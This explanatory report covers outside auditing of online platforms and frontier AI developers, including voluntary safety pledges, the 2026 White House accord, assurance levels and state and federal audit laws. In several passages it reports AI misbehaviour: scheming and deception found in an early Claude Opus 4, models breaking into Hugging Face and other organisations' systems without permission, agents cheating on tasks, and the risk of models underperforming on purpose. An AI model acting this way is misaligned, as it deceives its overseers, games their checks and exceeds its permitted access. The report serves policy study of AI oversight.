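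The overall fall in negative conclusions is weaker evidence. KPMG calls it a steady improvement, but KPMG sells these audits. The two rounds are also harder to compare because four services were new in the second and X changed its auditor. By Zornetta's figures, first-round auditors found 132 duties wholly or partly breached, nine of them at X. In the second round X had none, partly because BDO had stopped judging some of the duties. The Commission was also pressing platforms with investigations, and audits weren't assigned at random, so we can't separate the effect of the audits from that of the regulator. For the duty to tell people what happened to their reports, negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43%.

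Holznagel proposes changes that would make later audits more informative. He wants auditors to stop skipping duties, to test platforms with dummy accounts and many trial complaints, and to ask outside experts for evidence. He suggests the European Commission could treat an inadequate audit as a breach of Article 37 by the platform, or question whether the auditor is qualified. Either would give a platform a reason to avoid the most lenient firm. The Commission is now collecting views for an evaluation of the whole Act, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

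### ChatGPT joins the list

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the AI chatbot must now be audited every year. Services that joined the list in 2024 published their first audits in late 2025, so OpenAI will probably publish its first in 2027.

The audit will probably be narrower than one of a social network. In the first round, auditors judged Google Search on 34 duties and YouTube on 65, because several rules about users' posts do not apply to search engines. Search engines must still assess and reduce systemic risks, which for a chatbot could include harm to users in a mental health crisis. Scott and Jahangir report that Google has already added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its own risk assessments.

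The audits can also cover a chatbot that is part of a platform. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images that people create elsewhere and post on X. An auditor that checked only whether X had a documented procedure could pass that assessment. An auditor that followed the European Contact Group's advice might not judge the assessment at all while the investigation continued.

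## Voluntary safety pledges by the leading AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The EU now requires a yearly audit of ChatGPT as a search engine, but no US federal law requires an outside audit of the models behind it. US administrations have relied mainly on voluntary pledges from AI companies.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and report their limitations. They also promised to protect the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

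According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, testing before release would be "carried out in part by independent experts". But as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time, the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The first version also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to test it.

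In May 2024, 16 companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks of its models. A company could therefore keep this promise by saying that no outsider took part.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

Two years after the first commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 companies had published evidence of keeping them. The paper divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' own wording. The promise to test models, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tested its models itself, whether outside experts did, and whether the tests covered all the listed risks.

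A company earned a point only if its own public documents, released by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Commitment | One thing a company had to show | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark audio and images made by AI | A watermark or a record of origin | 92% |
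| Report publicly on models | The model's limitations | 64% |
| Research risks to society | A safety team with adequate resources or authority | 55% |
| Share information about risks | Non-public information given to a government | 53% |
| Test for dangerous behaviour | Tests by outside experts | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Work to help citizens understand AI | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | AI systems included in the reward scheme | 34% |
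| Protect model weights | A programme to detect insider threats | 23% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues give 17% instead of 23% for the protection of weights, which is the lowest of the eight scores either way. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which they list in the introduction among the companies with zero but give full marks in the detailed results.

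All 16 companies had promised testing by outside experts, but only eight had published evidence of it. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that had not. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested for all the listed risks, and only those two had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. The high score for watermarks is inflated because companies that made no audio or images automatically received full marks.

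A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores could also be too high, since Wang and colleagues relied on companies' descriptions of their own conduct. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

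The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would be enough and require companies to report, for example after six months, what they have done about each promise.

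### How outside testing works

Since 2023, outside testing of unreleased models has become fairly regular at some companies. One of the best-known testers is METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) describes the terms of one such test. OpenAI gave METR access about four weeks before release, under a confidentiality agreement. It also let METR see the model's written reasoning, which ordinary users could not see.

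METR's conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model, so this outside evaluation contained some self-assessment. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR noted that its other published reports had not required such approval. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so unlike the usual auditor it has no fee to lose. However, it has used free access and computing credits, and it could still lose its access.

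In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised against using that version even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Apollo's work gave Anthropic a useful warning and the public a rare look at an unfavourable finding, but Anthropic decided for itself whether the fix was good enough.

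Governments also test AI models by agreement with the companies that make them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessments. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center assess early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

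An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a newer voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable when a test concerns biological weapons or hacking, but it is less clear why the rules on who gets access, and when, should also be secret.

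Even a government institute may depend on another's equipment. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any model. They co-authored the report, but it is unclear whether they could have repeated the test without the others.

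In all these cases, the developer decides which evaluators to admit and what they may see. Unlike a tax inspector, METR cannot demand a fifth week, and a company that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next time.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with a few weeks of access depends heavily on the developer's staff, who know where earlier tests went badly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

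OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

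Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and Korbak may still have shared something that was confidential under OpenAI's rules. Some confidentiality rules are necessary, because a leak about a model's hacking abilities could help criminals. But OpenAI both writes the rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator and decides who has broken them. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI's remaining researchers may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

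On the day of the 2026 accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before those models broke into Hugging Face, as Duball recounts in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Testing without permission

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without asking the developer. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of its own tests, including how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. The Chinese financial site East Money reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

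Google had one model at 8.0% and another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. An audit of Google's safety procedures could easily miss this difference, since the same company made both models. The exact percentages depend on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, so the gap between the best two models may not mean much, but a different choice would be unlikely to remove a gap of 50 percentage points.

No company can delay such tests or insist on approving the report, but it can close a tester's account. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models also risk legal threats, so some have called for a "safe harbour" to protect them. The companies' low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws suggests that many had done little to invite such work.

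Testing from outside also cannot reach models that a company uses only internally, or its records of what went wrong during development. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and no experiment on its public products would have revealed that.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

That incident and others like it led to a new pledge. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

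The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, has published it. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) summarises its four commitments:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that its models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
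2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's arrangement resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. It also combines self-assessment, internal audit and outside audit, which the 2023 commitments did only loosely. In 2023 the companies promised outside testing of their models, whereas the auditor under the accord assesses a company's controls. That could reveal more, because a control that fails will affect many models. But as the certified chemical plants showed, an auditor can approve a company's procedures without finding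 out whether they achieve anything.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the agreed dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
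| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 pledges, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The last promise is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold a meeting, so a company can miss the date without breaking its word.

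The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, but the minimum standards for the controls are not due until a month after that, so an auditor could agree a fee and a scope before knowing what it will check the controls against. Because the standards are "internal", a company might also write its own, much as Facebook defined "timely" for the auditor of its complaint handling.

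### What the accord leaves open

The companies pledged to hire auditors by 31 December but, as Stan points out, set no date for the auditors to complete their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract that day and then spend 2027 negotiating access.

The accord also does not define who counts as a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define independence or set rules on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and ask it to review a narrow part of them, while the other might give an unconnected team everything it asked for. A customer who heard only that both had passed an independent audit could not tell which audit was more thorough or independent.

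Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assurance, and would probably gain from a rule that auditors must be accredited, meaning formally recognized as competent and impartial. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who do the work badly. Both have a commercial interest in such rules, but the Gujarat experiment supports them on conflicts of interest. Under the accord, the companies again choose and pay their auditors.

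There is also no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that no enforcement mechanism accompanied it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers about their products. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit might still face action by the commission or a lawsuit. One that quietly failed to arrange an audit would mainly risk embarrassment, which is much the same threat that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on.

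The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, which is sensible because directors can order a repair or delay a release. But if the company does not publish the findings, outsiders will know only that an audit took place, and researchers repeating the 2025 scoring exercise would again have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

### The case for voluntary action

The administration mainly argues that regulation would slow American companies down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes existing rules as onerous and criticizes the cost of complying with a different law in each state. At the signing, Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" already under way and said outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models.

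The claim that the models are too complex for government inspectors is partly right, since the developers employ many of the people who understand their systems. But it is an awkward claim to make in an accord that relies on an outside auditor to inspect those systems. If the models are too complex for a government inspector, a private auditor with a few weeks of access will struggle too, unless the company gives it a great deal of help, which it could also give a government inspector.

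According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a more modest case, presenting the layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. He called the accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called for slower development, said the risks were very real and the companies had to work together to win the AI race safely.

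Voluntary action has advantages that do not depend on trusting these executives. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, acknowledge that it lets companies try different methods and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. It can also begin quickly. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to the end of 2027 and Congress is still debating bills that would require audits. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. If auditors try several approaches now, legislators can learn from the results, provided the companies publish enough about them.

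Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who does not sell audits, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argues that the companies make unsafe decisions because the harm falls on other people. An accord without penalties does not change that, although the courts may make the companies pay for some of the harm. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

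The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. The Biden administration had called the 2023 commitments a "critical step" and had also said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies intended to keep those commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress had passed no such law, and five of the same companies signed another set of promises at the White House.

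## Proposals for auditing frontier AI developers

The 2026 accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors, but it doesn't specify who may audit them, how much the auditors may see, or who would notice a bad audit. Some proposals would build a profession of private auditors to settle these questions, while others would license private regulators that compete for customers. Several legislatures have passed or drafted laws of their own, and some critics think auditing is the wrong remedy.

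Brundage and colleagues have a detailed plan for private auditors to judge the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead people about its developer. A developer has many models, including some that only its own staff use. It may also protect its public product well but poorly secure the computers that store its model weights. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved.

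### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor can check directly rather than take on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its own practices | Already, in early pilots |
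| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals, training and test logs, incident records, staff interviews | That the parts it sampled are typical and nobody is deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
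| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware | Very little, apart from unknown flaws in the checking tools | Possibly late 2027 |

In giving dates for the top two levels, Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guessed, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-2 audit would cost about a million dollars or more, and that the top two levels would cost several million a year. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and they suggested that it might one day be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

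The levels would let customers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. But a company could still advertise the lowest level, AAL-1, as if it were a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit.

### Why testing through the public interface is not enough

Anyone can test a released chatbot by typing questions into it. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. An AAL-1 auditor can also switch off safety filters and read the model's written reasoning, but still mostly observes the model's behaviour from outside.

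One difficulty is that audits can miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. An auditor who tries 5,000 such prompts, chosen at random, has about a 61% chance (0.9999^5,000) of seeing no dangerous answer. If customers send the model a million such prompts a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), argue that auditors need to see inside the model. With access to its weights, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to show it. Auditors can use documents about the training data and the company's own tests to decide where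 to look. Adan and colleagues draw on this work to argue that black-box access is not enough to rigorously assess many safety properties, even when evaluators have full control over the design of their tests.

Deeper access does not guarantee that an auditor will find a fault, since researchers still understand only part of what happens inside these models. Black-box tests remain useful because they do not need the company's permission, so a sensible system would combine them with audits that have deeper access.

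### One claim at two levels

Suppose a company says that it tested its new model's hacking skills before release, that they were below its danger level, and that the model it tested is the one it sells.

| Part of the claim | Audit at AAL-1 | Audit at AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's hacking skills are below the danger level. | The auditor runs standard tests for three weeks and finds nothing alarming. It could miss skills that appear only with unusual prompting. | The auditor tests for longer, with every safeguard removed, and looks for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. |
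| The company tested the model before release. | The auditor reads the company's account and largely accepts it. | The auditor repeats a sample of the tests, reads the release records and interviews staff. |
| Customers get the same model. | The auditor relies on the company's word. | The auditor compares a statistical "signature" of the model it tested with that of the model on sale. |

The AAL-1 auditor could report that in three weeks it found no evidence of dangerous hacking skills. The AAL-2 auditor could add that the company had followed its own release procedure, and could catch a company that had published only its most favourable test results. The signature would also make it harder for a company to show inspectors one product and sell another, as PIP did.

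Neither auditor could rule out a second, more capable model that the company had hidden. To detect one, an auditor would need a reliable account of how the company used its computing power, which is part of AAL-3. Even that account might miss a small hidden training run or tampering with the monitoring equipment.

### Who checks and pays the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the accountants who audit publicly traded American companies. Congress created it after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

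The body would be a non-profit so that it could pay more than the civil service, but a government would approve its standards. The industry could try to capture it, since few people understand frontier AI and many of those who do have worked for the companies. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a significant share of the board seats and let several governments appoint members. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough for the body to enforce.

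They also propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate and specialist ones, for example in biosecurity. Graduate students and professors could train for it and do paid audit work, which would bring in people whose careers do not depend on the AI companies.

Cooling-off periods would require researchers who leave a developer to wait before auditing it, and auditors to wait before joining a company they had audited. This would remove the temptation to please a future employer, but a long wait would exclude many of the people who know the systems best. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no shares in the company.

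They want to end the "auditee pays" arrangement too, but they do not choose a replacement.

| Who could pay | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor underestimates a risk. | Some insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies, and a true catastrophe may be uninsurable. |
| A fund run by a regulator | The company cannot reward a lenient auditor. | It needs a regulator with the power to collect the money. |
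| Business customers in sensitive sectors | They want to know whether the product is safe. | They may care less about harm to other people. |
| A levy on the whole industry | Every developer contributes, including those that would avoid an audit. | If the industry runs the fund, it may favour lenient auditors. |

If developers had combined revenues of 100 billion dollars a year, a levy of 0.01% would raise 10 million dollars, enough for about ten AAL-2 audits at a million dollars each. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work. The Gujarat experiment provides some of the best evidence available, and it supports a central fund, but only when combined with random assignment and repeat measurements. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on payment by the end of 2026, but both the accord and a new Illinois law leave the developer to pay.

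### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private organisations more power than an auditor has. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, check compliance and could fine companies. The regulators would compete for customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

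Private regulation is attractive because governments struggle to hire AI experts and take years to revise a rule, while a private regulator could win customers by inventing a cheaper and better test. But a company could also choose a regulator for being lenient. This resembles the "auditee pays" problem, though the stakes are higher because the private regulator also writes the rules.

Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent this, but licensing works well only where the government can measure outcomes, which is fairly easy for car accidents and much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a lenient regulator's customers have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a strict regulator's have 0.2%. After five years, the lenient regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the strict one about 99%. The government would probably see two clean records and have no reason to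 prefer the strict regulator.

*Both eyes open* (2023), a paper that models these markets mathematically, warns that it is easy to choose the wrong incentives. If the government pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, a regulator whose tests deter every company earns nothing, so regulators have little reason to improve their tests. The paper recommends paying them routinely and withholding the money when the government finds they missed something they should have caught. The government would then need to make some checks of its own. The paper also raises the possibility that AI companies might buy up successful regulators.

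A later variant, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would make participation voluntary and protect companies that join from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. It expects some of the private bodies' staff to come from the AI industry and have a financial interest in the companies. Its suggested remedies include making staff sell their shares and limiting how many may come from the industry.

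### What became of the idea in California

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes an early version of SB 813 that would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. The state's attorney general would have designated these bodies. The office of Senator McNerney, who introduced the bill, said the private bodies' standards would be voluntary and public.

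Immunity would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have left injured people without their main remedy if the certifier had done its job badly. Brundage and colleagues warn against this kind of exchange, in which a company gets broad legal protection for a shallow audit by unqualified people.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and when they should lose that status, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No developer has to hire one. The law contains no immunity, and if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The developer may pay the auditor, as long as the payment does not depend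 on the result.

The final law therefore lacks both the compulsion that Hadfield and Clark wanted and the reward in the original bill. It could still fill a gap in the 2026 accord, since a company that hired a state-designated auditor could show that the auditor had met published criteria. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that nobody may offer an AI audit without registering. It also reports that Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing law.

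BSA, a software industry association, objected that California was building a system to govern auditors before establishing where independent verification was necessary, and that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for auditors. The second objection is fair, because the law requires the agency to "consider" whether an auditor has enough technical expertise but does not define "enough". In November 2026 the governor released a plan for carrying out the state's new AI laws. Fathom (2026), the organisation that sponsored SB 813, said the plan reflected many of its recommendations.

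### The laws on frontier models

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one template. The laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act also covers general-purpose models, and companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

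| | What it requires of outside evaluation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Independent outside evaluations, if the company can find a qualified evaluator | Voluntary to sign. In January 2026 Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed. |
| California's SB 53 | No outside audit. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. | Law |
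| New York's RAISE Act | No outside audit. The disclosure rules largely follow California's. | Law, since amended |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of large developers | Law, with audits from 2028 |

The EU Code calls for more outside testing than California or New York does, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and a company that cannot find one may be able to skip the outside testing.

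Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers companies with revenues above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. From 1 January 2028 at the earliest, each must hire an auditor every year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law reflects a broader shift in regulation from disclosure to verification.

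The Illinois statute gives the auditor access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish the report. These terms are much stronger than those of the accord.

But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. It also largely writes the standard, because one of the legal duties the auditor checks is whether the company follows its own safety plan. A company with a modest plan could pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan. The statute also lets the company redact the report, for reasons such as trade secrets or security, before sending it to the state. An official who suspected that the company had removed an embarrassing finding would have to ask for a fuller copy, which the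 company could also redact. This is weaker than the EU's audits of online platforms, where the public version may omit passages but the Commission receives the full report.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

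Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on private verification. Fathom (2026) welcomed its introduction in July as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party checks. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes the framework easier to update as models change but could leave evaluators judging a company by standards it chose itself.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, much as an airliner needs approval before it carries passengers. The developer would have a strong reason to cooperate, because withholding information would delay the release. The Boeing case suggests that the main difficulty is that a regulator without enough experts may approve a product on the manufacturer's word.

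The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see decisions as the company made them and would not have to negotiate for a few weeks of access before each release. But evaluators who stay in one company for years may grow too close to its staff. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

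In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had written and circulated confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. A developer could therefore choose an evaluator whom nobody had found competent, and by the time officials could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it. A defender could still argue that a licensing system would take years to build and would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, and that a court would protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that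 part because the wording was "not precise enough".

### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers have a serious argument for limiting access. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and every outsider with access to a model's weights is another possible source of leaks. An auditor who works for several competitors could also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

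Other industries manage similar risks by letting outsiders read sensitive documents on the company's premises or on computers that it controls. Illinois allows developers to impose such conditions and even to restrict note-taking. Limits on note-taking make a good audit difficult, because a second auditor cannot easily repeat work that the first could not record. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested a technical alternative, a secure computing environment that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

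The cost of an audit is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A million-dollar audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins, though that figure leaves out the company's own engineering time and any delay to a release. The same price would be a heavy burden for a start-up, which is a good reason for a revenue threshold. Brundage and colleagues note that if only careful companies pay for audits, they are at a disadvantage against careless ones. Companies that already want audits therefore have some reason to support a law that makes their competitors pay for them too.

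The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. They thought this workforce, with help from universities and larger firms, could probably cover most developers at the lower levels of assurance but not at the highest. Requiring more audits than competent people could carry out would encourage quick, poor ones. Illinois moved its start date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station. The extra year gives auditors time to recruit, though companies have little reason to pay for training before audits are required.

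Auditors may also refuse the riskiest work. A small non-profit that publishes a damaging report could face a lawsuit from a company thousands of times its size. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, while ensuring that someone remains liable if the system then causes harm.

### Critics of auditing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that a poor audit can give false assurance and even excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. They argued that any law requiring audits should specify who conducts them, what they cover, why and by what standards. New York City's hiring law leaves some of these points open, since it sets no pass mark and largely lets auditors decide what evidence to collect.

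Most of the proposals above try to answer this criticism with better audits. In *Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argues more broadly that audits tend to reduce social problems to narrow technical tests and can strengthen the largest technology companies, which have the money and expertise to shape the standards. It also worries that debating how to audit a system distracts from whether to build it.

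A careful audit could confirm that a system for scoring citizens works as its maker describes, and the system would still be objectionable. AI Now is right that auditors cannot settle whether such a system is acceptable. But its argument is weaker where people accept the product and worry about hidden faults. Most people who want AI models would like to know whether those models can break out of a test environment, which someone has to check.

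### Bans, liability and whistleblowers

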